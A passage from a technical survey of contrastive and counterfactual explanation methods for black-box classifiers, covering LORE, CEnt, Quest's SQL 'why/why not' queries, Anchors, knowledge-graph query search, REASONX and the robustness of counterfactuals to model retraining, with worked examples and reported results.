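Laugel and colleagues then ran three explanation methods on the rows where more than a quarter of the nearby other-label rows were unjustified. One method was a version of LORE that returned examples instead of rules. The share of its examples that were justified was 0.70 on iris, 0.83 on an artificial dataset, 0.98 on recidivism and 1.00 on both Boston classifiers. LORE matched or beat the other two methods in every case. The iris result probably rests on only a few flowers, because the whole test set has about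 45. Pockets are therefore frequent, but on the larger datasets LORE seldom returns an example from one, even for the rows most at risk.

Laugel and colleagues suggest that LORE does well because it minimises the number of changed columns rather than the distance, so its counterfactuals tend to be further away. *Unjustified Classification Regions and Counterfactual Explanation* (Laugel, Lesot and colleagues, 2019) likewise reports that less local explanations reduce the risk, and that the choice of learning algorithm strongly affects it. The finding about locality is in tension with the usual advice to keep the neighbourhood small. A small neighbourhood helps the tree find the nearest boundary, but that boundary may belong to a pocket.

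How much a pocket matters depends on what the user wants to explain. *Adequate and fair explanations* (2020) replies that a counterfactual with little connection to the training data can still be valuable because it explains the classifier's behaviour, even though it is usually a poor explanation of the phenomenon the classifier is meant to model. A loan applicant whose changed application falls in a pocket would still be approved, and a lender auditing the model may find the pocket more useful than anything else the audit turns up. The objection does hold for the physician, who wants to learn about the disease.

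A counterfactual can also satisfy the definition without being close to any real applicant. The two-column lender approves a single connected region, so an applicant with an income of 10,000 thousand and no debt is justified as long as the training data contains one correctly approved row. *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourses for Machine Learning* (2020), a review, cites work that lists proximity, connectedness and stability as separate requirements. Checking connectedness also requires training rows, which someone with only query access to the black box may not have.

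### CEnt: a path search with limits

*CEnt* (El Zini, Mansour and Awad, 2023) changes both the neighbourhood and how it finds the contrast. It first trains a variational autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress each row into a few numbers and reconstruct the row from them. It then measures distance between the compressed rows. This is meant to account for correlations between columns that a column-by-column distance misses. CEnt selects 1,000 neighbours, half with the fact and half with the foil, and trains a local decision tree on them.

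CEnt then treats the tree as a graph and searches for the path with the lowest total weight from the applicant's leaf to a leaf with the foil. This resembles the weighted search that van der Waa and colleagues proposed for foil trees, but the weights represent the difficulty of changing a column instead of the accuracy of a leaf. All steps have the same weight by default, and a user can specify, for instance, that changing jobs has twice the weight of moving house. If a column may change in only one direction, as age does, a step in the wrong direction has infinite weight. CEnt leaves columns that cannot change, such as race, out of the tree's inputs.

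That last choice guarantees that no answer will involve a change of race, but if the black box treats two otherwise identical applicants differently because of race, a tree without that column cannot reproduce the difference. LOREsa keeps the column in the tree and filters the rules afterwards, so an auditor can still lift the restriction to see any dependence on race.

CEnt's costs don't correct the foil tree's choice of leaf either, because a step's cost doesn't depend on the size of the change. With equal costs, the search would still pick the income of 60 on the five-question tree.

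To turn a path into an altered row, CEnt moves each column on the path past its threshold by a small random margin and leaves the others alone. It tries up to 50 alternatives until the black box assigns one the foil, and reports failure if none succeeds. El Zini and colleagues tested it on four tabular datasets against seven other counterfactual methods and report that its examples were closer to the original rows. They did not include LORE in the comparison. The black boxes were a logistic regression and a small neural network with 17 hidden neurons, so the results are little evidence of how CEnt performs on tree ensembles.

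### Replacing the surrogate

Even with a good neighbourhood, the surrogate may have the wrong form to match the black box. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (Bouyahia and Kalogeratos, March 2026) compared a linear model, an ordinary decision tree and a neural decision tree as LIME surrogates on eight datasets. The black box was a neural network with four hidden layers. A neural decision tree starts as an ordinary tree, replaces each yes-or-no split with a gradual transition, and then adjusts all the splits together to match the black box. Fidelity was scored with R-squared, which measures how well the surrogate predicts the black box's numerical output on nearby rows. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.

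| Dataset | Linear | Ordinary tree | Neural tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Housing | 0.297 | 0.890 | 0.960 |
| Diabetes | 0.886 | 0.562 | 0.920 |
| Ames Housing | 0.865 | 0.506 | 0.713 |
| Wine | 0.321 | 0.395 | 0.518 |

The neural tree came first on seven of the eight datasets, and the linear model came first on Ames Housing. The ordinary tree, the kind that LORE and foil trees use, beat the linear model on six datasets but did much worse on Diabetes and Ames Housing. A tree approximates a slope with a series of steps, so where the black box's output changes steadily, the tree's thresholds may not match any real jump in that output.

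The neural tree has higher fidelity, but its rules are less exact because its splits are gradual and a row partly follows both branches. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos argue that one can still trace a path and read off conditions, but a condition such as "income at least 40" only approximates what the surrogate computes. The neural tree's explanations also varied more between runs on some datasets. On Digits, repeated explanations had an average similarity of 0.816, against 0.961 for the ordinary tree and 0.980 for the linear model.

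*Beyond Linear Surrogates* (Shrestha, Dubey and Liu, December 2025) tests a surrogate made of straight segments that meet at chosen thresholds. The method, HF-LIME, draws its rows directly from a ball around the explained row instead of weighting them by distance as LIME does. Across five datasets, three kinds of black box and six neighbourhood widths, its average prediction error was 64.8% lower than LIME's. An earlier method, LEMON, uses the same ball sampling with a linear surrogate, and its error was 47% lower than LIME's. Most of the improvement therefore came from better sampling, and the segmented surrogate cut LEMON's error by a further 32%.

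The width of the neighbourhood also mattered. For a random forest on a diabetes dataset, HF-LIME's error rose from 0.009 at the narrowest setting to 0.060 at the widest, and LIME's rose from 0.072 to 0.419. The bends in HF-LIME's surrogate are thresholds of the kind a contrastive rule needs. But the method sums each column's contributions before presenting them, so the applicant receives another list of weights.

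## Quest: a pair of database queries for "why" and "why not"

Foil trees and LORE produce rules for a person to read, but a computer can also run such rules on the table itself. Quest, a framework from the Technical University of Darmstadt, writes its explanations as database queries so that they can be run this way. It answers a question about one row with two queries, one selecting nearby rows that receive the fact and the other selecting nearby rows that do not.

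### Conditions that a database can run

A relational database keeps data in tables, and a relational query computes a new table from the stored ones. The simplest queries in SQL, the most common query language, name a table and a condition, and the database returns every row that meets the condition. Geisler (2021), in *Quest*, the short abstract that introduced the framework, gives the example capital-gain > capital-loss, for census data on people's incomes. As a complete query, it reads:

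`SELECT * FROM people WHERE capital_gain > capital_loss`

The database compares the gain and the loss in each row. It returns a person with a gain of 5,000 and no loss, and leaves out a person with a gain of 3,000 and a loss of 4,000.

This condition relates two columns. The trees in foil trees and LORE test one column at a time, so they can only approximate the diagonal boundary with steps. Suppose gains and losses are spread evenly from 0 to 10,000, and a tree divides both columns into ten equal bands. The diagonal cuts ten of the hundred squares in half. The tree must give each square one label, so it gets 5% of the rows wrong, and it needs a long list of conditions to achieve even that.

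### How Quest builds the pair

*Demonstrating Quest* (Geisler, Hättasch and Binnig, 2022) describes the procedure. The user supplies a trained classifier, a dataset and the row to explain. The user can also set an accuracy threshold and a budget, the maximum total number of predicates (single conditions) in the two queries.

Quest has three kinds of surrogate, which it calls explainer templates.

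| Template | Shape of the region | Suitable columns | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | Rectangles, possibly several | Numbers and categories | Wind speed from 10 to 50 and rainfall from 15 to 40 |
| Linear model | One side of a straight boundary | Numbers on comparable scales | Petal width at least equal to petal height |
| Distance-based model | Round, centred on the row | Numbers | Petals with a similar ratio of width to height |

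Quest first discards the templates that don't suit the table's columns. It creates several candidates from the rest, each with its own settings, its own subset of the columns and a small starting neighbourhood around the row. It then enlarges the neighbourhoods in steps and trains each candidate on the dataset's rows inside its neighbourhood. In Quest, accuracy means fidelity on these local rows. Growth stops when accuracy falls below the threshold. During this process, Quest drops candidates that look unpromising because of a small neighbourhood, a complicated query or low accuracy. It picks the candidate with the largest neighbourhood among those that meet the threshold and the budget, and writes the two sides of its boundary as queries.

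A Quest user can therefore read the limits of the neighbourhood in the query, whereas a LIME user has to guess how far the weights apply. However, Quest trains on existing rows, which may be scarce near the boundary, so gaps in the data can misplace its thresholds, as they can with LORE.

Preferring large neighbourhoods can also reduce accuracy. With a threshold of 90%, Quest chooses a candidate with 91% accuracy over one with 99% if the less accurate one has a slightly larger neighbourhood, and the extra errors may lie right at the boundary.

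A candidate can pass even if its surrogate has no boundary at all. The lender approves incomes of at least 40 with debts of at most 15. If incomes again run evenly from 20 to 60 and debts from 0 to 30, only 10% of applicants with incomes below 45 get a loan. A surrogate that refuses everyone is therefore 90% accurate on this neighbourhood, which covers 62.5% of the table. A tree with the lender's real conditions would be more accurate, but a small budget could rule it out. Quest's default evaluation metric, the AUC, would reveal the problem, since a surrogate with a constant output scores 0.5, but Geisler and colleagues make the metric's influence on the final choice optional.

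### The wind-turbine example

Geisler and colleagues illustrate the result with a classifier that decides from wind speed and rainfall whether a turbine is safe to operate. They give no units. For a row labelled "safe", a decision tree yields this pair:

Why: 10 < WindSpeed < 50 AND 15 < RainFall < 40

Why not: 10 < WindSpeed < 100 AND 15 < RainFall < 60 AND (WindSpeed ≥ 50 OR RainFall ≥ 40)

The two ranges in the "why not" query define the neighbourhood, and the bracket selects the part where the surrogate's label is "prohibited". The "why" query covers the safe region, which measures 40 by 25, or about a quarter of the area of the 90 by 45 neighbourhood.

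The query printed in the paper is missing the brackets. SQL evaluates AND before OR, so this version would match rows inside the neighbourhood with a wind speed of at least 50, or rows anywhere with a rainfall of at least 40. Four test rows show the effect.

| Wind speed | Rainfall | "Why" query | "Why not" query with brackets | "Why not" query without brackets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 25 | selected | not selected | not selected |
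| 70 | 30 | not selected | selected | selected |
| 5 | 80 | not selected | not selected | selected |
| 120 | 20 | not selected | not selected | not selected |

The printed query selects the third row as a case of "prohibited", although that row lies outside the neighbourhood, where nobody has compared the surrogate with the classifier. A local accuracy check would not catch this mistake, because both versions of the query select the same rows inside the neighbourhood. The last row also lies outside, and neither version selects it, which is correct because the explanation does not apply there.

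The ranges also need rewriting, because some databases reject an expression such as 10 < WindSpeed < 50. Others evaluate the first comparison as 1 or 0 and then check whether that result is below 50, which it always is. Written out in full, the pair of queries contains ten comparisons, which is a lot for two columns and would exceed a budget of eight.

### Anchors: one rule, on one side

The closest earlier method is Anchors. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, define an anchor as a set of conditions that the row meets and that nearly settles the output, whatever the other columns hold. For a row x, a black box f and a distribution D of altered rows z, a rule A has

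precision(A) = probability that f(z) = f(x), for z drawn from D among the rows that satisfy A

coverage(A) = probability that a row drawn from D satisfies A

The rule A is an anchor if its precision reaches a chosen level, which Ribeiro and colleagues set at 95%. The method returns the anchor with the highest coverage among those it finds.

The search starts from an empty rule, which applies to every row, and adds one condition at a time, keeping the ten best candidates at each stage. To estimate a candidate's precision on a table, it holds the candidate's conditions fixed, fills in the rest of the row from a validation dataset, and submits the result to the black box. It draws more samples for the candidates that are hardest to rank, and accepts a rule only when there is sufficient confidence that its precision is high enough. The search trains no second model, although Geisler describes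 Anchors as using a surrogate. An anchor's precision is therefore a direct estimate for the classifier, under the chosen distribution.

For the refused loan applicant with an income of 35 and a debt of 10, "income < 40" is a perfect anchor because everyone it covers is refused, and it covers half the table. But the opposite condition, "income ≥ 40", is not a contrastive rule, since half of the applicants it covers are refused because of their debts. Quest could return "income < 40 OR debt > 15" for the refusal and "income ≥ 40 AND debt ≤ 15" for the approval. An anchor can join conditions only with AND, so it could not express the first query, and Anchors does not search for the second.

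Anchors also works poorly close to the decision boundary. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a person whose probability of earning more than $50,000 is 57%, according to the black box. Almost any change to this person's row reverses the output, so the anchor needs nine conditions, including race, sex, marital status and country. They concede that a LIME explanation may be preferable in such cases. Applicants who narrowly miss approval are also close to the boundary, and they have the most practical reason to ask "why not?".

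Unlike Quest, Anchors has published measurements. On three tables, with three black-box models tested on each, average precision on unseen rows ranged from 93.4% to 99.7%, and a single anchor covered 1.1% to 28.6% of rows on average. Ribeiro and colleagues also asked 26 students with some training in machine learning to predict a classifier's outputs on new rows and to answer only when very confident. The share of correct answers varied with the dataset and the number of explanations.

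| Dataset and explanations seen | Correct with anchors | Correct with LIME | Rows attempted with anchors | Rows attempted with LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census, one | 100.0% | 68.3% | 43.1% | 89.2% |
| Census, two | 87.4% | 89.9% | 62.3% | 78.5% |
| Recidivism, one | 97.8% | 98.1% | 24.6% | 55.4% |
| Recidivism, two | 95.8% | 72.9% | 45.4% | 63.1% |

Anchors had a large advantage in two of the four comparisons and was slightly behind in the other two. Its users attempted fewer rows in all four, which is sensible when a rule covers few rows. The students did not have to work out what change would produce another output, so the study did not test the "why not" side. The paper on REASONX, a later system, did include Anchors in a measured comparison.

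### What the pair adds, and what it leaves to the user

Because Quest returns queries, a lender can run the "why not" query on past applications and retrieve the approved ones near the applicant's. If the query returns nothing, no past applicant falls in the recommended region. If it returns 200 rows, the lender can run them all through the classifier and count how many receive a different output. Geisler and colleagues also suggest that a data scientist could store the pair of queries and use it to retrieve rows from the same neighbourhood in a different batch of data.

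Quest does not look for the smallest change that would reverse the output. For the turbine row with a wind speed of 30 and a rainfall of 25, adding 20 to the wind speed or 15 to the rainfall would cross the surrogate's boundary. The two queries contain both thresholds, but the user has to do the subtraction and decide how to compare wind with rain. A database can do part of this by sorting the rows from the "why not" query by their distance from the original. The top result is then a real case, although it may differ from the original by more than the smallest change needed.

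A retrieved row also describes a different applicant, who may differ in columns the query does not mention. Each candidate uses only a subset of the columns, and the 2022 demonstration limits explanations to two columns so that it can draw them. An applicant who matches an approved case on those two columns may still be refused because of a third. A validity check on the applicant's own row, with only those two columns changed, would reveal this.

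Classifiers with more than two labels cause another difficulty, because Quest's surrogate separates the fact from all other labels, whereas a foil tree separates out the foil. If a lender can approve an application, refuse it or refer it to a human underwriter, the "why not" query for a refusal mixes approvals with referrals. An applicant who satisfied it might be referred instead of approved. Neither the abstract nor the demonstration paper describes separate answers for each alternative, but a user could probably avoid the problem by relabelling the outputs as "approved" and "not approved" before running Quest.

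### The published evidence

Both papers name accuracy, coverage and class balance as measures for judging a pair. Coverage is the area of the neighbourhood or the share of the original rows inside it, and class balance compares the two sides. The 2021 abstract proposes using these measures to compare Quest with LIME and Anchors, but it gives no results. The 2022 paper describes a demonstration in a Jupyter notebook, an interactive programming document, with datasets that include synthetic data and the census table. The notebook displays the measures beside each explanation, but the paper reports no values for them and no user study. The paper calls query pairs intuitive for data scientists, but this is a design argument that nobody had yet tested.

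The third publication, *Introducing quest* (Geisler and Binnig, 2022), is a four-page workshop paper. According to TU Darmstadt's *Paper on ML explanations accepted to HILDA 2022 workshop*, its initial evaluation shows "anecdotally" how Quest works alongside existing methods on one real-world table. An anecdotal comparison can illustrate the queries, but it cannot establish how often they are right.

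Geisler and colleagues promised to publish the source code once they had finished the first version, but no release appears to have followed. TU Darmstadt lists Geisler as pursuing a dissertation on explainability, begun in March 2020, and no finished thesis appears to be public. Without code or measurements, nobody can tell whether Quest's search finds good pairs on a real tree ensemble, or how long it takes. The argument for relational queries as a form of explanation does not depend on this search, since conditions found by any method could be written in SQL.

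### Query-by-Browsing: the user supplies the labels

Learning a query from labelled rows is much older than Quest. In *Query by Browsing*, Dix and Patrick (1994) built a database interface for people who know which records they want but find it hard to write the query. The user ticks some wanted records and crosses out some unwanted ones. A variant of ID3, a standard decision-tree algorithm, learns to separate the two groups. The interface then displays the result as a query and highlights every record the query selects.

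Their example is a small bank table, in which the user has ticked McCawber and Maxwell and crossed out the rest.

| Customer | Title | Balance | Overdraft limit | User's mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parkin | Ms | 575 | 0 | crossed |
| McCawber | Mr | −101 | −100 | ticked |
| Windsor | Mrs | 27,629 | −9,999 | crossed |
| Coney | Dr | −730 | −1,000 | crossed |
| Green | Ms | −15 | 0 | crossed |
| Maxwell | Mr | −7,329 | −5,000 | ticked |

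The simplest perfect query is title = 'Mr'. If the algorithm cannot use gender information, it first picks balance < overdraft-limit, a comparison between two columns, which selects McCawber, Green and Maxwell. It then separates Green from the others by testing whether the balance is above −100. The final query finds customers who have exceeded their limit and are at least 100 overdrawn.

Both queries reproduce all six marks. Dix and Patrick point out that the query about titles is not wrong, since it accounts for the examples, but here the user knows what they meant and can reject it or mark more records. With a black box, the marks come from the classifier, and no user can say which query matches how it assigned them. Someone would have to test altered rows, for example by changing Maxwell's title to "Ms" and resubmitting the record. Quest trains on existing rows, so the same ambiguity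 arises whenever two columns are correlated in the data.

Dix and Patrick also give good reasons for showing the query and the selected records side by side. The records alone may not show whether a salary threshold is 15,000 or 15,500. The query text alone is easy to misread, especially where it combines AND, OR and NOT, and looking at a few records can settle its meaning. Showing both would have exposed the turbine query's missing brackets, because the display would have highlighted rows far outside the neighbourhood.

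The interface is still in development. Dix's *Query-by-Browsing* documents the current web version, in which hovering over a row displays the sequence of conditions that selected or rejected it. Dix's *Query-by-Browsing has user explanations* (2025) adds a way for users to mark a column as important or exclude it from the learning. They can also mark a single cell as important or unimportant for one record, which affects the tree mainly near the leaf that the record reaches. Quest's only comparable controls are the choice of data, thresholds and metric. With a black-box classifier, excluding a column carries the same risk as in CEnt, because the classifier may still use that column.

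### Queries over a knowledge graph

*Searching for explanations of black-box classifiers in the space of semantic queries* applies the idea to inputs such as sound recordings and images, whose raw values mean little to people. Experts describe a set of example items in ordinary terms, and a knowledge graph (a store of facts and general relations between terms) connects them. The method then searches for a query that selects the same items as the classifier.

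In the paper's worked example, a classifier analyses the sound of patients' coughs and recommends that patients 3, 4 and 5 seek medical advice. Patient 1 has a sore throat and patient 2 has dyspnoea (difficulty breathing). Patient 3 has both, and patients 4 and 5 each have a sore throat and a cough, one dry and one loose. The knowledge graph classes both coughs and dyspnoea as lung findings. A query's recall is the share of patients with the label that it selects.

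| Query | Patients selected | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sore throat and a lung finding | 3, 4, 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Cough | 4, 5 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Sore throat | 1, 3, 4, 5 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Dyspnoea | 2, 3 | 0.50 | 0.33 |

The best query depends on the term "lung finding", which appears in none of the five descriptions but which the database infers from the graph. If a query is slightly too broad, the method can present it with its exceptions, such as "sore throat, except patient 1".

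The search, called KGrules-H, starts with a detailed query for each item that received the label and merges similar queries into more general ones. One test used an ordinary table of 8,124 mushrooms with 22 categorical columns, so that KGrules-H could be compared with existing rule methods. The black box was a small neural network.

| Rows used to find the rules | Fidelity, KGrules-H | Fidelity, RuleMatrix | Fidelity, Skope-rules |
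|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 92.70% | 94.53% | 97.01% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 99.90% | 98.50% |
| 4,000 | 100% | 100% | 96.85% |

With 4,000 rows, KGrules-H and RuleMatrix both reproduced every output of the network on the held-out mushrooms. KGrules-H used ten rules with an average of 14.2 conditions, and RuleMatrix used seven with an average of 1.43. On this plain table, the knowledge-graph method therefore used rules about ten times as long for the same fidelity. The network classified every mushroom correctly, so fidelity here equals accuracy on the true labels, as in several of the foil-tree tests.

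An image test suits the method better. In the CLEVR-Hans3 dataset, one class consists of pictures with a large cube and a large cylinder, but in the training pictures the large cube is always gray. A neural network trained on them recognised only 16% of that class in test pictures where the cube was not always gray. The search found a query with perfect precision for a large gray cube, a large cylinder and a large metal object, which exposes the network's reliance on gray. The experimenters already knew about the bias and had "gray" in their vocabulary. A bias involving a property outside that vocabulary would not have shown up in this form.

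Rafael Penaloza reviewed an earlier version of *Searching for explanations of black-box classifiers in the space of queries*, which the journal rejected. He objected that the classifier never uses the experts' labels. The published paper acknowledges that nothing guarantees a link between the terms in a query and the classifier's own workings, and mentions "summary of predictions" as another name for such a result. It also warns that richer descriptions make it easier to find a query that fits by coincidence. Quest partly avoids these problems because its queries use the classifier's own input columns.

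All the queries so far select rows from a table or items from a graph. *ExplAIner* (2026) develops a language for querying the model itself when all its inputs and outputs are yes-or-no values. It builds on an older language called FOIL (the name is unrelated to foils), which cannot express some central explanation queries that ask for an optimal answer. The new language covers contrastive and distance-based questions, and a computer can answer any fixed query with a fixed number of calls to a SAT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once.

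## REASONX: composing queries over a surrogate tree

REASONX queries the regions of a decision tree, so it can describe a combination of values that no past applicant has had, whereas a Quest query can only return rows already in a table. REASONX also does some of the arithmetic that Quest leaves to the user, such as finding the smallest change that leads to the foil. One query can combine paths from several trees, the user's own conditions ("my age stays the same") and a distance to minimise.

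State and colleagues let the tree be the classifier itself, a global surrogate or a local surrogate. The answers are always exact for the tree, but when the tree is a surrogate, they can still be wrong for the black box.

### Building queries from constraints

A linear constraint compares a weighted sum of columns with a number, as in "income ≥ 40" or "x1 + x2 < 5". A path through a decision tree joins several constraints with AND. Paths that lead to the same label are alternatives, joined by OR. State and colleagues call a set of alternatives a theory.

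The user's conditions take the same form. "Income = 35 and debt = 10" describes one applicant completely, "income = 35" describes everyone with that income, and "new age = old age" prevents a change of age. For a categorical column, REASONX creates one 0-or-1 column per category and requires exactly one of them to be 1. This prevents answers that require someone to have two jobs at once, which LORE's code can produce.

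Six operators turn these pieces into queries.

| Operator | What it does |
|---|---|
| inst | Lists the paths in a chosen tree that give a row a chosen label with at least a chosen confidence |
| cross | Joins every alternative in one theory with every alternative in another |
| sat | Discards the combinations that no values can satisfy |
| projection | Keeps only the chosen columns or rows, along with whatever the other conditions imply about them |
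| inf | Adds the requirement that a distance be as small as possible |
| relax | Replaces a strict inequality such as x < 3 with x ≤ 3 − ε, where ε is a very small number |

For a surrogate, a path's confidence is the fidelity at its leaf.

The algebra is closed, meaning that every operator returns a theory that another query can use. SQL has the same property, since its queries return tables that other queries can use. An applicant who has found the incomes that lead to approval can therefore use a second query to find which of them also satisfy a different model. If minimisation fails because no smallest distance exists, inf still returns a theory, adding an impossible constraint such as 0 = 1 that sat or a later query can handle like any other.

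### The worked example

State and colleagues use a tree with a single split. It gives a row label 0 if x1 + x2 < 5 and label 1 otherwise. The row to explain is (2, 2), which receives label 0, and the user does not allow x1 to change. With F for the original row and C for the contrast, the query works as follows:

1. The inst operator finds the path that gives F label 0, which is F1 + F2 < 5.
2. A second inst finds the path that gives C label 1, which is C1 + C2 ≥ 5.
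3. The cross operator joins both paths with the user's conditions: F1 = 2, F2 = 2 and C1 = F1.
4. The sat operator keeps the combination because some values satisfy all of it.
5. Projection onto C leaves C1 = 2 and C2 ≥ 3, which is the contrastive rule.
6. For the nearest example, inf minimises |C1 − F1| + |C2 − F2|. With C1 fixed, this equals C2 − 2, and its smallest value is 1, at C = (2, 3).

If x1 could change, the rule would be C1 + C2 ≥ 5, and every point on the line from (2, 3) to (3, 2) would be equally near.

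The distance in step 6 uses absolute values, which are not linear, so REASONX introduces an extra number t for each column and requires both C − F ≤ t and F − C ≤ t. Minimising the sum of these numbers reduces each t to the size of its column's change, which gives the L1 distance. A second option, L∞, uses a single t for all columns, so it measures only the largest change.

The two distances produce different kinds of answers. If we divide each change by the column's range (40 for income, 30 for debt), the nearest approved row under L1 for the applicant with an income of 35 and a debt of 10 is (40, 10). Under L∞, the necessary change in income already makes the distance 0.125, so debt can move by up to 3.75 in either direction without increasing it. Every row with an income of 40 and a debt between 6.25 and 13.75 is equally near. In the tests by State and colleagues, L1 always gave a single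 point for a fully specified row, while L∞ could give a whole region.

REASONX minimises the distance separately for each leaf that gives the foil and returns all the results. On the five-question tree from the section on foil trees, it would list an income of 60 thousand (25 thousand away) and an income of 40 thousand (5 thousand away). The foil-tree method returned only the first.

### Partly specified rows and fixed columns

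If the user sets x1 = 2 and leaves x2 open, the query covers every row with x1 = 2 and label 0, which means every x2 below 3. The contrastive rule is still x2 ≥ 3, but the distance to the contrast has no minimum, because rows in the group can get arbitrarily close to x2 = 3 without reaching it. The relax operator solves this by limiting the group to x2 ≤ 3 − ε, which makes the nearest pair (2, 3 − ε) and (2, 3). The paper swaps these two values, which would put the contrast on the label-0 side of the split.

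The nearest example for a group is the one for the member closest to the boundary. An applicant in the same group with x2 = 0 would still have to raise x2 to 3.

State and colleagues also demonstrate constraints on Adult, the census table, treating a predicted income above $50,000 as a credit approval. The tree predicts a refusal for a 19-year-old man with no capital gain. REASONX returns two contrastive rules, one requiring a higher capital gain and the other requiring both a higher gain and a higher age. When the user fixes the age, only the first rule remains, and the nearest contrastive example has a capital gain of $5,119.01. The user then replaces the age of 19 with "19 or younger". The required gain stays the same, and the answer now includes the condition that the contrastive example has the same age as the applicant, whatever that age is.

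*Reason to explain* (State, Ruggieri and Turini, 2023) illustrates such a query with an invented loan dialogue. A refused applicant, aged 35, needs at least €10,000 and asks for two ways to get it. The options are to pay off a car lease or to be ten years older. The applicant finds the second option odd, asks about people with the same details who are 35 or younger, is told they are always refused, and suspects age bias. If the tree is a surrogate, "always" is true only of the tree, and the black box may approve some of these people. To find out, someone would have to generate rows that fit the profile and submit them to the black box.

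Users can add and withdraw constraints as they go. Unlike CEnt, REASONX keeps unchangeable columns such as race in the tree. An auditor can therefore fix every column except one sensitive one and ask whether any contrast remains.

State and colleagues ran this audit on 1,000 Adult rows. They compared a decision tree with a surrogate of an XGBoost model.

| Model and tree depth | Age alone changes the label | Sex alone | Age and sex together |
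|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree, depth 3 | 4.3% | 0.0% | 4.3% |
| Decision tree, depth 5 | 9.5% | 12.0% | 17.5% |
| XGBoost surrogate, depth 3 | 5.1% | 6.9% | 13.2% |
| XGBoost surrogate, depth 5 | 4.2% | 4.8% | 10.1% |

The paper concludes that the decision tree depends more on sensitive columns than the XGBoost model does. This holds at depth 5, but at depth 3 the XGBoost surrogate has the higher percentages. The two surrogates imitate the same XGBoost model, so at least some of the difference between 6.9% and 4.8% comes from the surrogates. An earlier version of the paper, with 100 rows, reported the opposite, with hardly any effect for the decision tree and 26% for age and sex together in the XGBoost surrogate. For a column with two recorded values, such as sex, an auditor can avoid this uncertainty about the surrogate by swapping the value in each row and submitting the changed row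 to the black box, which takes 1,000 queries for 1,000 rows.

### Estimating fidelity inside a rule

REASONX can test a contrastive rule directly on the black box. It samples 10,000 points uniformly from the rule's region and reports the share that the black box classifies as the foil. It samples with hit-and-run, a random walk that repeatedly picks a random direction from the current point and moves to a random point along that line inside the region. If the rule describes a single row, one query is enough.

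This is a better measure than the fidelity of the whole tree, or even of a single leaf, because a user's constraints may cut a leaf's region down to a small part where the surrogate is much worse. State and colleagues point out that the estimate must then be repeated. But the result still depends on where the region ends. For example, the surrogate from the first section approves incomes of at least 38 with debts of at most 15, while the black box requires an income of 40. The surrogate's rule has no upper limit on income, so the user has to set one before sampling.

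| Upper limit on income | Share of the region that the black box approves |
|---|---|
| 45 | 71.4% |
| 60 | 90.9% |
| 200 | 98.8% |

The surrogate makes the same mistake in all three cases. A higher limit only adds incomes that would clearly be approved. An applicant who plans to do just enough to satisfy the rule should therefore set a low limit, or test the nearest example on its own.

Sampling also requires every categorical and ordinal column to have a fixed value, because uniform sampling over mixtures of discrete and continuous columns is computationally intractable. If any of these values is missing, or the continuous columns have no limits, REASONX reports the fidelity as "not available". This is a serious restriction on tables such as the South German Credit dataset, where a user would have to fix 17 ordinal columns out of 20 to get an estimate. Nearest examples are easier to test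 because REASONX always gives their discrete columns definite values.

Uniform sampling treats all combinations in the region as equally likely. The estimate may therefore differ from the share of real applicants who would get the foil, for example if high incomes with low debts are common among them and low incomes with low debts are rare. State and colleagues considered sampling from an estimated data distribution instead, but that requires an extra dataset, which may have very few rows in the region.

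One published check of this kind uses an XGBoost model. The model predicts an income above $50,000 for a man with a substantial capital gain, and the rule for the opposite prediction requires a gain of at most $4,243.50. The rule's fidelity is 0.9982, so the model's prediction differed from the rule's on about 18 of the 10,000 points. The nearest example, with a gain of exactly $4,243.50, has a fidelity of 1, but its printed label is "above $50,000", the fact rather than the foil. This is probably a misprint, since the example lies on the edge of the rule's region.

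### When the lender retrains the model

A contrast can stop being valid if the model changes before the applicant has acted on it. In the worked example, suppose a new model splits at x1 + x2 = 6. A query can require both trees to give the original row label 0 and the contrast label 1. With x1 still fixed at 2, the lower bound on x2 rises from 3 to 4. An applicant who followed the earlier advice and moved to (2, 3) would get label 0 from the new model.

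State and colleagues simulated retraining by splitting the Adult dataset in half and training a tree on each half with the same settings. For people without a higher level of education, the first tree predicts an income above $50,000 if their capital gain is between $5,095.50 and $6,457.50, or above $7,055.50. For the second tree, the ranges are $5,119 to $5,316.50 and above $7,073.50. The top range in each tree also has a minimum age of about 20. The first tree's nearest example has a gain of $5,095.51, about $23 below the second tree's lower limit. Even a gain of $6,000, well above the first tree's minimum, would fail because it falls between the second tree's two ranges. The combined query returns the ranges that satisfy both trees.

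This approach needs the second model, which nobody has when the applicant asks. State and colleagues acknowledge that it gives no guarantee against unspecified future changes. Other researchers have tried to find counterfactuals that remain valid after changes not yet known, but their success depends heavily on the kind of change.

In *Robust to Which Model Change?*, Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026) generated counterfactual examples for neural networks on four tabular datasets and tested each one on 200 altered versions of the network. Some versions had small random parameter changes. Others were retrained with resampled data, a different random starting point or a different architecture. On average, the small parameter changes altered 0.95% of test-set predictions, and retraining on resampled data altered 4.92%.

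Those percentages understate the risk to an applicant. On breast cancer data, 96% of the counterfactuals found with the method of Wachter and colleagues remained valid after the parameter changes, but only 50% did after retraining from a new starting point. Counterfactuals lie close to the decision boundary, where a small shift is most likely to change the prediction. If a new boundary is equally likely to move towards the applicant or away, a counterfactual exactly on the old boundary has a 50% chance of remaining valid.

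One method has a formal guarantee for small parameter changes, and 94% of its breast cancer examples survived them, but only 11% survived a new starting point. RobX moves an example towards a training row where the model's output is stable. At least 99.4% of its examples survived for each kind of change in each dataset, but they were also the furthest from the original rows. On a home-equity credit dataset, a stricter setting raised the average distance from 0.959 to 1.367 without making the examples more robust.

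These results are for neural networks, and trees may behave differently. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* describes work on random forests by Forel and colleagues, who treat a counterfactual's survival as a probability over the randomness of retraining. Two newer methods also make the level of protection explicit. *A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) lets the user set a minimum average probability for the foil across an ensemble of models. *Provably Robust Bayesian Counterfactual Explanations under Model Changes* (2026) derives a bound that guarantees validity for a model change of a given size, but a lender using it would still need to know how large its next update will be.

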